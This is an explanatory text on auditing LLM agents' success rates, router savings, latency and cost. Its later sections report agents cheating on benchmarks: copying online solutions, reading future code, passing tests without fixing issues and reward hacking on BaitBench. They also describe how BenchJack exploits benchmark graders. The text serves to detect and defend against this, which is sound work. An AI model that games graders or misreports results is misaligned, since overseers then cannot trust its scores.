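A router avoids paying for a rejected first attempt, but it has to predict which tasks are hard. Let φ be the share of tasks that it sends to the strong model, and let ρ be the strong model's price divided by the cheap model's. If all tasks use the same number of tokens, routing divides the cost by

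ρ / (φ × ρ + 1 − φ).

If a router sends 2% of tasks to a strong model that costs 25 times as much per token as the weak one, the system is 16.9 times cheaper than one that always uses the strong model. But hard tasks often take longer, and if that 2% uses ten times as many tokens per task as the rest, the system is only 4.9 times cheaper. A developer who counts requests but ignores their length can therefore greatly overstate the saving.

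The saving also depends on how well the router separates easy tasks from hard ones. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that is right 90% of the time and a strong one that is right 99% of the time. A router that gives the cheap model a 90% chance on every task would be correct on average but couldn't separate the tasks. To reach an overall success rate of 98%, it would have to send about 89% of tasks to the strong model, and the cost would fall by only about 11%.

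### Judge errors multiply with the number of models

Researchers often compare routers with an oracle router, which uses hindsight to pick the best model for each task. If several models solved the task, the oracle picks the cheapest of them. Nobody can deploy an oracle, because it needs every model's answer and a grade for each one before it chooses. It sets an upper limit on what choosing one model per task could achieve, and developers can use its choices as training labels for real routers.

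When a judge grades the answers, each extra model adds another chance that a wrong answer will pass, just as a retry does. If the judge passes 10% of wrong answers, a question that four models all get wrong will appear solved 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), and one that 21 models all get wrong will appear solved 89% of the time. These figures are probably too high because they assume the judge's errors are independent.

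If all four models get the same 20 of 100 questions wrong, the oracle would appear to solve about seven of them, raising the supposed upper limit from 80% to 87%. A wrong pass for the cheapest model also exaggerates the possible saving, because the oracle then chooses that model even though its answer was wrong. Wrong rejections have the opposite effect and can make a solvable question look unsolvable.

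Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, found both kinds of error on a large scale. They gave 51,689 questions to each of four models from Google's open-weight Gemma 4 family, producing 206,756 question-model pairs. A judge scored each response 0, 1 or 2, and only a 2 counted as solved. For two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (many academic subjects) and MedQA (medicine), they also compared the letter the model chose with the answer key.

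| Test and grading method | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, judge | 42.4% | 58.3% | 15.9 points |
| MMLU, exact match | 53.2% | 82.1% | 28.9 points |
| MedQA, judge | 38.1% | 88.8% | 50.7 points |
| MedQA, exact match | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40.4 points |

A developer who relied on the judge would undervalue the larger model on MMLU and overvalue it on MedQA. Garg and Sagtani think the judge gave full marks to confident medical prose even when the multiple-choice answer was wrong.

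The exact-match figures are also flawed because they leave out responses in which the software couldn't find an answer letter. On MMLU, this excluded 12.4% of the smallest model's responses and 5.4% of the largest model's. Counting these responses as wrong would change the gains to about 31 points on MMLU and 42 on MedQA. The judge's estimate of the gain would still be too low on MMLU and too high on MedQA.

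Truncation may explain part of the disagreement between the judge and exact match on MMLU. Garg and Sagtani limited responses to 256 tokens on MMLU, which cut off 65% of them, and to 512 tokens on MedQA, which cut off 57%. If a response names the right letter but stops in the middle of its explanation, exact match counts it as correct, but the judge may mark it as incomplete. Garg and Sagtani don't measure how much of the gap comes from truncation and how much from the judge's preferences.

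Truncation also distorts cost and latency, because a response cut off at the limit costs less and finishes sooner than a complete one. The distortion differs between models if some write more than others. On the study's coding questions, the smallest model wrote 50% to 65% more tokens than the largest, which would also reduce the smallest model's price advantage.

By the judge's scores, 17.0% of the questions were not solved by any model. The paper compares this with "exact-match-implied" rates of unsolvable questions, but those rates are the largest model's error rates. For example, the largest model got 82.1% of MMLU questions right, so the paper gives the unsolvable share as 17.9%. Smaller models may have solved some of the questions that the largest one missed.

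On MedQA, that difference could be large. By the judge's scores, the largest model failed 11.2% of questions, but only 3.0% went unsolved by all four models. The 16.7% rate implied by exact match therefore doesn't show that the judge's 3.0% is too low. Whether a question is unsolvable also depends on which models are available. DeepSeek-V3 solved 46.7% of a sample of MMLU questions that no Gemma model had solved, again by the judge's scores.

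The study is also limited to single questions rather than agent tasks, where one wrong choice can affect every later step. Its judge had the same weights as the second-largest of the four models, so it was in effect grading its own answers when it scored that model. This overlap doesn't directly affect the gains in the table, which compare the smallest and largest models.

### Routers that nearly always pick the same model

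Garg and Sagtani also trained three routers on 12,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The correct choice for each instruction was the cheapest model that had received full marks from the judge, which was the smallest model 79.3% of the time. All three routers learned to choose the smallest model almost every time, so their accuracy was about 79.3%, no better than always using that model. A router trained on random numbers instead of features of the instructions did just as well.

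Giving the rarer choices more weight in training made a router use all four models. This is weak evidence for Garg and Sagtani's conclusion that routers can learn the task, because the reweighted router identified the correct choice 31% of the time on average across the four models, compared with 25% for guessing.

They also partly blame the collapse on the judge's harsh grading of larger models on knowledge tests. But the routers were trained only on Alpaca, so the judge's errors on MMLU and MedQA can't have affected them. The imbalance between the labels is a better explanation. Judge errors may have contributed to that imbalance, but Alpaca has no answer key to check this against.

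Routers can also overuse the most expensive model. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) tested routers on RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers and costs from 11 models. As the budget per question rose, several routers came to send nearly every question to GPT-4, the strongest model. An oracle that picked the best-performing model for each question, and the cheapest one when models tied, chose GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of questions.

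In 94.7% of the test questions, equally good models were available at different prices, so the routers had many chances to overpay. A typical router scores each model on each question and picks the highest-scoring model within budget. Lai and colleagues separated those scores into each model's average and the part that varied from question to question. For three types of router, the average alone favoured the more expensive of two equally good models in 93% to 99% of cases. The remaining part favoured it in 46% to 49%, close to chance. The routers had learned that the expensive models were better overall and applied that to questions where they were no better.

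A router can collapse into always picking the same model. If it always picks the cheapest one, it saves a lot of money but has a low true success rate, which a lax judge may hide. The success rate stays high if the router always picks the strongest model, but then it saves almost nothing.

### What routers have saved in tests

Published savings vary widely, mainly because the studies compare different things. The largest saving here, an average of 85.2%, comes from *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Most of the researchers work at Martian, which develops model routers. To calculate it, the team ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks and worked out how cheaply an oracle could match the best single model.

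An oracle router, which chooses between models after seeing their results, can look too good even when code does the grading, because it benefits from lucky answers. Suppose two models each solve a question half the time, independently. If each answers once, there is a 75% chance that at least one is right, and the oracle picks a correct answer whenever there is one. A router that has to choose beforehand can only achieve 50%.

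Fowler and colleagues correct for this bias by estimating what the oracle's result would be if each model answered many more times. The correction lowered the oracle's average accuracy only from 89.4% to 88.8%, but raised its average cost from 5.42 to 8.30 cents. The estimate is uncertain because their simulations needed about 50 answers per question before the bias followed a predictable curve, and their data had ten. The 85% is also a limit for an oracle, not a result from a working router.

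The paper's title refers to a different figure, an 82% reduction in errors. The system achieves this by asking all 21 models for ten answers each and having a free, perfect judge pick a correct one if there is one. The paper describes this as an improvement at matched cost, but its table lists an average cost of $9.34, compared with $0.17 for the best single model. An ordinary judge would also have about 210 chances to accept a wrong answer.

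Working routers save less. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers that chose among 13 leading models on ten datasets. The baseline was GPT-5, the single model with the highest average accuracy. The best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, but several others couldn't match it at any setting. A commercial router from OpenRouter, which chose from its own set of models, was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms.

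The 31.7% figure probably makes the best router look slightly better than it is. By definition, it comes from the cheapest setting whose measured accuracy at least matched GPT-5's, but a developer would have to choose a setting before seeing the results. GPT-5 had a similar advantage, though, because the researchers also identified it as the best single model after seeing the results.

Judging can also be expensive. It accounted for about $500 of the $2,772 that Li and colleagues spent on models in this part of the benchmark. A cascade that uses a judge on every task would have to include judging in its running costs.

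The most relevant result for agents comes from *TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which ran a coding agent on 100 software issues from SWE-bench Verified and let each router choose a model at every step. The benchmark's own tests, not a judge, decided whether the agent had solved each issue. The costs include failed runs and prompt-caching charges.

| Router | Issues solved | Total cost | Cost per solved issue |
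| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (Claude Opus 4.6 for every step) | 74 | $54.73 | $0.74 |
| UncommonRoute, trained | 75 | $25.66 | $0.34 |
| SR-KNN | 75 | $55.61 | $0.74 |
| UncommonRoute, rule-based | 73 | $172.56 | $2.36 |

The trained router cut the cost by 53.1% with nearly the same number of successes. SR-KNN saved nothing, and the rule-based router cost about three times as much as no routing, even though most of the models it could choose from were much cheaper than Opus.

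Switching between models may explain part of that cost, because each model has its own cache and a new model has to process the conversation from the beginning. Yang and colleagues give a 13-step example in which the system switched from cheaper models to the strongest tier at step 9. That step cost $0.037, compared with $0.010 when the strongest tier had handled every earlier step. The mixed run was still 39.6% cheaper overall, but a router that switched back and forth often could lose its savings.

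The 53.1% is good evidence that routing can save money on real agent work, but it may not apply to other work. The 100 issues weren't a random sample, and they all came from two Python projects, 82 from Django and 18 from Astropy. The trained router had also learned from other SWE-bench issues, so it might save less on unfamiliar kinds of task. Commonstack AI, which makes the winning router, hosts the benchmark's code. With only 100 issues, the test could also miss a real difference of several points in the success rate.

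### What a latency figure includes

Latency can refer to several times. Time to first token is the wait before a response starts to appear, which matters most in a chat. Total wall time is the wait until the task is finished, which matters more for an agent working in the background.

A model can start responding quickly but take a long time to finish, or the reverse. Suppose one model starts after 0.5 seconds and writes 2,000 tokens at 50 per second. It finishes after 40.5 seconds. Another starts after 3 seconds but writes only 600 tokens at 100 per second, so it finishes after 9 seconds.

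Li and colleagues estimated total time this way, from token counts and the speeds OpenRouter reported in January 2026. On the customer-service tasks of tau2-bench, a Qwen3 reasoning model took an estimated 262.1 seconds and GLM-4.6 took 32.4, although their accuracy and cost were similar. The researchers call these estimates indicative because speeds depend on the provider and its settings.

Averages can also hide slow cases, especially in a cascade. Suppose the cheap model from the earlier example takes 10 seconds, the judge 5 and the strong model 60. A task takes 15 seconds if the judge accepts the cheap model's answer and 75 if it doesn't. The 90th percentile in the table is the time within which 90% of tasks finish.

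| Setup | Median | Average | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model for every task | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Cascade with the perfect judge | 15 s | 39 s | 75 s |
| Cascade with the lax judge | 15 s | 34 s | 75 s |
| Cascade with the perfect judge, counting only the model that gave the final answer | 10 s | 30 s | 60 s |

With the perfect judge, the cascade cuts the average time by 35%, but 40% of users wait longer than they would have with the strong model alone. The lax judge makes the system look even faster because it accepts wrong answers instead of passing those tasks to the strong model. The last row leaves out the time spent on judging and on rejected attempts, which makes the average 9 seconds too low and hides that some tasks became slower.

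The median doesn't describe latency well enough, even for a single model. Garg and Sagtani measured one model with a median of 2.7 seconds and a 90th percentile of 5.3 seconds, and another with a median of 2.8 seconds and a 90th percentile of 3.7 seconds. They timed individual calls to each model, one after another, so these figures don't include time added by a router's decision, an escalation or a busy server.

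A router that takes 0.3 seconds to choose a model at each step adds 9 seconds to a 30-step agent run. Switching models can also delay the next response, because the new model has to process the whole conversation. If a call times out after 60 seconds and a retry succeeds in 10, the user waits 70 seconds, but a log that records only successful calls will show 10.

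## How can an audit tell a better agent from a looser standard?

When an agent's success rate rises, an auditor wants to know how much of the rise would remain if only the agent had changed. An audit can start by regrading the runs behind the old score, which takes the least work. Labelling runs by hand, reading transcripts, attacking the benchmark and testing on private data take more work and come later.

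### Regrade the old runs

Suppose an agent scored 50% under one judge and definition of success, and its successor scores 64% under a new judge and definition. If the developer kept the old agent's trajectories, the new judge can grade those too.

| | Old standard | New standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old agent | 50% | 58% |
| New agent | not graded | 64% |

Suppose the old agent scores 50% under the old judge and 58% under the new one, and the new agent scores 64% under the new judge. The old agent's behavior hasn't changed, so 8 of the 14 points gained come from the standard and 6 from the change of agent. But the split can depend on the order of the changes. If the old judge gave the new agent 60%, counting the change of agent first would attribute 10 points to the agent and only 4 to the standard. An auditor should therefore score both agents with both judges.

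*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the order matters a great deal. The researchers' software wrote and revised instructions for a model that drafts analyst reports. A rubric rewarded tags that cite evidence, and the model learned to write the tag in place of the number it was meant to support. The researchers added a check for missing numbers and ran the process again. A separate judge compared reports from both runs with reports from before any revisions.

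At first, this judge treated the tags as a defect, although the task required them. The researchers then explained the format in the judge's instructions and had the judge regrade the same stored reports. The table gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, that the revised system won.

| | Original judge instructions | Instructions that explain the format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
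| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

The repair accounts for 25.5 points of the 64.8-point rise if the judge's instructions change first, but only 0.4 if the repair comes first. The larger figure is the better estimate of what the repair achieved, because the original instructions penalised reports for following the required format. Someone had to read the judge's reasons to find this out, since the arithmetic alone couldn't show it.

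An audit can also count the verdicts that changed in each direction. If the pass rate on 100 runs rises by 8 points, the rise might come from 10 failures that became passes and 2 passes that became failures. Reading those 12 runs would show whether the new standard corrects grading errors or accepts failed work. Grading the old runs again with the old judge would show how many verdicts change by chance.

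Regrading the old agent's saved trajectories under the new standard costs little beyond storage and judge calls, and it can reveal changes in the judge, the wording, the pass threshold or the excluded runs. It works only if the trajectories contain the evidence the new standard requires. A check that queries a database can't run on screenshots, and if the new rules forbid internet access, the old agent has to do the tasks again without it.

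Regrading also does not show that the remaining 6 points are real. If the developer chose the new agent because the new judge scored it highly, some of those points may come from failures that the judge passed by mistake.

### Label a random sample and correct the rate

To find wrong passes, people grade a random sample of runs, ideally without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which agent produced each run. Their labels give the judge's true and false positive rates. The auditor can then solve the earlier equation for the true success rate:

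p = (judged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form. The correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 1,000 runs and has a TPR of 0.95. The table shows the corrected rate for two FPRs and the sampling error, calculated from Lee and colleagues' variance formula for a random sample of 200 labelled runs.

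| | FPR = 0.20 | FPR = 0.40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrected success rate | 66.7% | 54.5% |
| 95% margin of error | ±6.6 points | ±10.6 points |
| The same, with unlimited judged runs | ±5.4 points | ±9.3 points |
| Margin from the 200 human labels alone | ±6.5 points | ±6.9 points |

The same 70% can therefore mean two quite different success rates. As the last row shows, with an FPR of 0.40 the auditor would get a more precise answer by ignoring the judge and reporting the share of the 200 runs that people passed. With an FPR of 0.20, the two methods are about equally precise at 1,000 judged runs, and judging more runs would narrow the margin by little more than 1 point at best.

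Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they placed on this scale would have improved on human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini would have. A developer who can afford 200 labels should check whether the correction improves on using those labels alone.

The formula also fails when a judge finds no failures. If a judge passes every run and has a TPR of 1, the corrected rate is (1 − FPR) / (1 − FPR), or 100%, however many failures the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on judges for transaction agents, concludes that when a judge reports a failure rate of 0%, the true rate could be any value unless independent human data narrows it.

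### Why old labels go out of date

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes as often on the new runs as it did on the labelled ones. Using the judge to improve an agent tends to make this assumption false, even if nobody tries to game the score.

Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 runs. The judge marks 48 of those runs as failures and passes the other 12, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 20%. The developer then fixes 30 of the 48 failures that the judge caught. The agent now fails 30 runs, including the 12 that the judge passes, so the FPR has doubled to 40%.

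The agent's true success rate has risen from 40% to 70%. The judge has a TPR of 0.95 and passes the agent 78.5% of the time. Correcting that rate with the old FPR gives 78%, which overstates the improvement by 8 points. Training can make the error larger by producing new responses that the judge wrongly accepts, as happened in the rubric experiments at Scale AI.

Old labels are even riskier for comparing two agents. If the same error rates are used to correct both agents' scores, the corrected difference is the judged difference divided by TPR − FPR. For an imperfect judge that beats chance, this divisor is between 0 and 1, so the correction enlarges the difference but cannot reverse it. If the judge scores the worse agent higher, the correction increases that agent's apparent lead.

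*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The share of correct answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. A judge that guessed would score 0.

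| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

PPI++ starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to adjust them:

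p = human rate in sample + λ × (judged rate on other runs − judged rate in sample).

The method sets the weight λ to reduce random error, and λ falls towards zero when the judge's verdicts carry little information. It is the only method in the table that puts the right model ahead, but its interval still excludes the true difference.

This is an extreme case, in which the judge was close to guessing on one model. In mathematics, Mistral Large was more reliable, and its error rates for the two models did not differ significantly. Gemma led Qwen by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler tested single answers from unrelated models. Two versions of one agent may fail in more similar ways, but an auditor can't know whether they do without labelling runs from both.

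Fresh labels from people reveal when a judge has become more lenient in practice, whatever the cause. The main drawback is the time people spend labeling, which recurs with every important new version. The labels won't reveal that the written definition is too loose, because the labelers apply the same definition. Labelers may also miss cheating that leaves a correct-looking result.

### Read the transcripts

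An auditor has to look at how an agent got its result to find out whether it copied the answer or found a way around the task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a language-model tool to search its past evaluation logs for cheating and published the findings in December 2025.

CAISI looked for and found agents that got the solution from somewhere they weren't supposed to, and agents that satisfied the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

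| Benchmark | What the agent did | Confirmed successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (40 hacking challenges) | Found a published solution online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 software issues) | Read a later version of the code, which contained the fix | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the issue | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench (15 security tasks) | Produced the required effect without using the specified vulnerability | Several tasks, across five models |

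On SWE-bench Verified, the five cases would lower o4-mini's success rate by only 1 percentage point. The small CVE-Bench set is more vulnerable because one wrongly passed task adds almost 7 points to the success rate if each task counts once. Several models also found the same loopholes there, so whichever model used them most often could have an advantage in a comparison.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess the secret string that solves a Cybench challenge, and none succeeded. Some coding agents edited the tests, but the benchmark restores them before grading. Counting attempts would therefore greatly overstate their effect on the score.

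Those logs came from models that are now old, and the effect isn't always small. In METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the time horizon changed from hours to hundreds of hours depending on how METR treated cheating.

CAISI's method started with model reviewers that flagged too much. An early rule might flag any internet search, or any successful solution that differed from the official one. People read the flagged transcripts, refined the rules and saved their own labels to test later versions. Several models reviewed each transcript independently, and their disagreements helped the team find unclear rules. The reviewers raised fewer false alarms when given the intended solution, whether the agent had passed, and what did and did not count as cheating.

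People confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, so the table should contain few false alarms. CAISI says the tool may still have missed cases. To estimate how many, an auditor would have to read a random sample of the transcripts that the tool did not flag. The sample would have to be fairly large, because if 1% of those runs involved cheating, a sample of 50 would include none of them about 60% of the time.

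The UK's AI Security Institute also uses transcripts in this way. It reports in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that profiling agents' activity has helped it guard against problems that would undermine its claims about models.

Reading transcripts also reveals differences in test conditions that a success rate doesn't show. CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that those evaluators ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had access. It has since moved its coding evaluations offline. Its old and new scores therefore come from different test conditions, and regrading the old runs can't fully correct for that.

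### Attack the benchmark before an agent does

Transcript review finds a loophole only after an agent has tried it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe BenchJack, a system that looks for loopholes in the benchmark itself. It uses a coding agent, in three stages:

1. The agent maps how the benchmark runs tasks and computes scores, and notes where the grader relies on something the tested agent can influence.
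2. It searches the code for eight types of flaw, such as reference answers within the tested agent's reach or a grader that trusts files the tested agent can change.
3. It tries to build a working demonstration that gets the highest possible score without solving any tasks.

The demonstration has to go through the benchmark's normal entry point and use only information and actions available to a tested agent, because much suspicious code is harmless in practice, whereas an unearned score is easy to verify.

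BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena. It achieved near-perfect unearned scores on nine of them. On the tenth, AgentBench, it got unearned scores on fewer than 90% of the tasks. Nearly all ten rely mainly on code for grading, so replacing a judge with code doesn't by itself make a score secure.

The number of flaws is a poor guide to how much they affect scores. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Ten single-task flaws in a 500-task benchmark could change a score by 2 percentage points, while one flaw that affects every task could raise it to 100%.

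These results show what a determined attacker could do, not whether agents with high published scores used the same flaws. An auditor would need the transcripts to find that out. But when an exploit can earn a nearly perfect score, the score alone can't show whether an agent solved the tasks or exploited the grader.

Repairs helped some benchmarks much more than others. After a coding agent patched each benchmark, the original exploit demonstrations almost entirely stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, only four patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The other benchmarks often had a deeper problem that requires a redesign, such as an agent and grader sharing the same environment.

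The researchers repeated the attack and repair for three rounds on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The exploitable share fell below 10% on all four and reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so they may have overlooked the same flaws.

A developer can start by running an agent that returns empty answers, a simpler test from the researchers' 30-question checklist. Any task this agent passes has a faulty grader. Neither this test nor BenchJack detects a definition of success that is merely too generous, because a grader can enforce a weak requirement without being exploitable. Patches can also change the standard, so the developer needs to regrade the old agent's runs, or run the agent again, before comparing its score with a new one.

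### Keep some answers away from the metric

Developers need held-out cases to test a revised judge or rubric, just as they do to test a revised prompt. They can use an anchor set, a group of cases with trusted answers that nobody uses to design the metric.

Zhang and colleagues built this separation into a system that develops its own metric. The metric combines small detectors, each for one defect, such as a program that crashes or a report that makes claims without citing evidence. The software chooses combinations that agree with ten labelled examples and behave consistently on a larger unlabelled set. A locked set of 40 to 48 tasks, which the software never reads, measures how well the metric works.

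To see which safeguards mattered, the researchers removed the rules that tied the report-writing metric to its labelled examples. In all three runs, the resulting metric passed 94% to 100% of what it graded, yet its selection score was perfect. Agents trained with it did about as well on the locked tasks as those trained with a working metric, apparently because practice helped even without useful grades. An agent's improvement is therefore poor evidence that its metric works.

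The locked set also showed that a metric's accuracy can depend on how the agent fails. In an early version of the experiment, a metric for a database task agreed with the correct grades 85% of the time. Most failures were queries that did not run, which code can detect easily. The researchers then gave the agent fuller descriptions of the databases, and its starting success rate nearly doubled. The remaining failures were mostly queries that ran but returned wrong values. A newly developed metric agreed with the correct grades only 50% of the time, although its internal score still rose during development.

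The separation is complete only for the metric. The part of the system that improves the agent uses results on the locked tasks to decide when to undo a change, so the agent's reported scores on those tasks may be slightly too high. People can cause the same leak by checking the anchor set after every revision and keeping the version that scores best, so the set needs new cases from time to time. A small set also gives only a rough estimate. With 40 cases and 80% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way.

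### Recompute the score on private data

For some tasks, an auditor can test more directly by scoring the agent's finished work on data the agent never saw. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used three machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the public score but not the private one.

In one task, the agent has to predict a number for records that belong to groups, such as readings from the same device. Part of each number depends on the record's features, and part is a fixed amount for the group. The same groups appear in the training and public test data, so an agent can average a group's past values. This doesn't help on the private data, which contain new groups.

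Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reviewed 1,258 runs by seven agents. On average, they classified 57.1% as reward hacking. A warning against shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The public scores were misleading, and the table gives the median loss when the researchers moved from public to private data. Prediction error is the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of a mistake.

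| Score | Runs classified as reward hacking | Other runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 25 points lower | 0.5 points lower |
| Prediction error | 1.005 higher | 0.012 higher |

About 70% of the runs in the last column also did slightly worse on private data, so an auditor shouldn't treat every drop as cheating. The drops don't depend on a judge, but the judges could see both scores before classifying the runs, so the table doesn't independently confirm their classifications.

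Whether the shortcut counts as cheating depends partly on definition. Averaging a known device's past values is ordinary practice if predictions will always concern the same devices. In half the runs, the agent had no instruction to produce a method that works on new devices. But the public score is wrong for a user who needs such a method, regardless of what the agent intended.

Private data must also differ from public data in whatever feature a shortcut relies on. If the private set had contained the same groups, the shortcut would have worked there too. Creating suitable data is easy for synthetic tasks but can be expensive for software issues or live websites. The method also can't show that a judge is too lenient if the same judge grades the private runs.

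### When the auditor and the judge make the same mistake

Language models can do much of this work cheaply, but their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20 of 100 failed runs, and a second model with the same error rate audits the passes. If the models' mistakes are independent, the auditor misses about 4 of the 20. If both models accept the same inaccurate accounts of failed runs, the auditor could miss all 20, and the audit would report complete agreement.

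Using a model from another family reduces this risk. Prasad and colleagues reclassified all their runs with GLM-5.2, which was not one of the tested agents. It labelled 59.5% as reward hacking and agreed with the original judges on 93.5% and 96.4% of runs. This agreement makes favouritism towards a judge's own family an unlikely explanation for the result, but it doesn't rule out mistakes common to all three models, particularly since the judges were guided by the private scores.

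How well a judge detects cheating also depends on the type of cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked several detection methods against human review on programming problems. A model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. In the BaitBench task that was hardest to classify, the labels were random, so no honest method could beat guessing. The two main judges flagged 11.7% and 21.0% of runs on that task, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.52.

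An auditor can look for shared mistakes by having people read some runs that both models passed. Checking only the runs where the models disagree saves time, but it misses the cases where both were wrong. Scores on private data and code that inspects the final state also provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model's verdict. Neither may be available for tasks such as writing a report, so human labels are the main check there. People also disagree on some runs, so an audit of these tasks can rarely confirm an improvement of only a few points.

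## How can cost and latency figures be checked?

When an audit lowers an agent's success rate, it also raises the measured cost per success. If 100 attempts cost $60 and the judge passes 75 of them, each success appears to cost $0.80. If a trusted check, such as code that inspects the final state, confirms only 50, the cost per success is $1.20.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
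| Cost per attempt | $60 / 100 | $0.60 |
| Cost per judged success | $60 / 75 | $0.80 |
| Cost per verified success | $60 / 50 | $1.20 |

A developer who reports $0.80 understates the cost of a real success by a third. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting both the cost per attempt and the cost per verified success.

The $1.20 cost per success is an estimate. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 40% to 60%, so the cost per success could be anywhere from roughly $1.00 to $1.50. The trusted check can also be wrong. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks, mostly using code, had scored as failures, and found that 10.7% had succeeded. If the check in the example made this mistake equally often, about 5 of the 50 failures would be successes, and the cost per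 success would fall to about $1.09.

### What belongs in the total

Dong and colleagues include model calls, tool calls, the computers the agent runs on, and verification in the total cost. The total should also cover retries, helper agents and router calls, which are easy to miss when separate software runs them. The $60 might break down as follows.

| Item, for all 100 attempts | Cost |
| --- | --- |
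| Main model | $38 |
| Retries | $7 |
| Helper agents | $6 |
| Router calls | $1 |
| Tools and computers | $5 |
| Checks during the run | $3 |

A developer who counted only the main model's cost and divided it by the number of runs the judge marked as successful would report $0.51 per success, less than half the cost per verified success.

Leaving out failed attempts has a similar effect. If failures and successes cost the same on average, counting only the 50 successful attempts would halve the reported cost to $0.60. Failures can cost more than successes, because an agent may keep trying long after it has lost any chance of succeeding. In one failed run that Dong and colleagues reviewed, the agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page stayed the same.

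The cost per attempt also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the software restarted 20 of the 100 attempts and the developer counted each restart as a new attempt, the cost per attempt would fall from $0.60 to $0.50. The cost per verified success would still be $1.20.

The total cost should include verification if the agent needs it in normal use, as when a cascade relies on a judge. The cost of human grading for a one-time audit is better reported separately, because users of the agent won't pay it on every task.

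### The argument for reporting cost

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators should report dollar cost alongside accuracy. Its main evidence comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The paper compares three published agents with simple methods that retry when an answer fails the problem's example tests. One of these methods, called warming, runs the same model up to five times and gradually increases the randomness of its answers.

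Warming's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best published agent. Two of the published agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than warming, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. Without simple methods to compare against, readers could credit a complicated design for gains that came from extra attempts. Kapoor and colleagues therefore think evaluations should control for cost even when researchers care only about finding better designs. They acknowledge that elaborate designs may help more on harder programming tasks.

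Kapoor and colleagues recommend dollar costs for people choosing an agent to use, but not for research on models. Price matters to buyers, but prices change over time and a large provider may charge less because of its size, neither of which reflects the quality of a model's design. They also ask evaluators to publish input and output token counts so that readers can recalculate costs at current prices. Dong and colleagues want reports to include the price schedule, the evaluation date and the hardware.

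A correct price can still mislead if the test doesn't resemble normal use. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, gives a model all the questions about a book at once. Looking up relevant passages then costs half as much as having the model read the whole book. But users usually ask one question at a time, and a model that reads the whole book has to process it again for each question. Kapoor and colleagues found that looking up passages was then more than 20 times cheaper, with roughly equal accuracy. Prompt caching would probably narrow the gap for users who ask several questions in a row.

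The cost of developing an agent also matters if few people will use it. In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues searched for prompts that were both accurate and short. With GPT-3.5, the new prompts cut the running cost by 53% at similar accuracy. The savings took 1,350 tasks to cover the cost of the search, so a developer who ran only 500 tasks would have lost money.

### What three leaderboards report

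*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, later work led by Kapoor and Stroebl, lists accuracy beside the total cost of running each benchmark. On the 300 web tasks from Xue and colleagues' study, SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 and Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577. SeeAct's success rate was about two percentage points higher, so it cost about $1.35 per reported success, compared with $13.14 for Browser Use.

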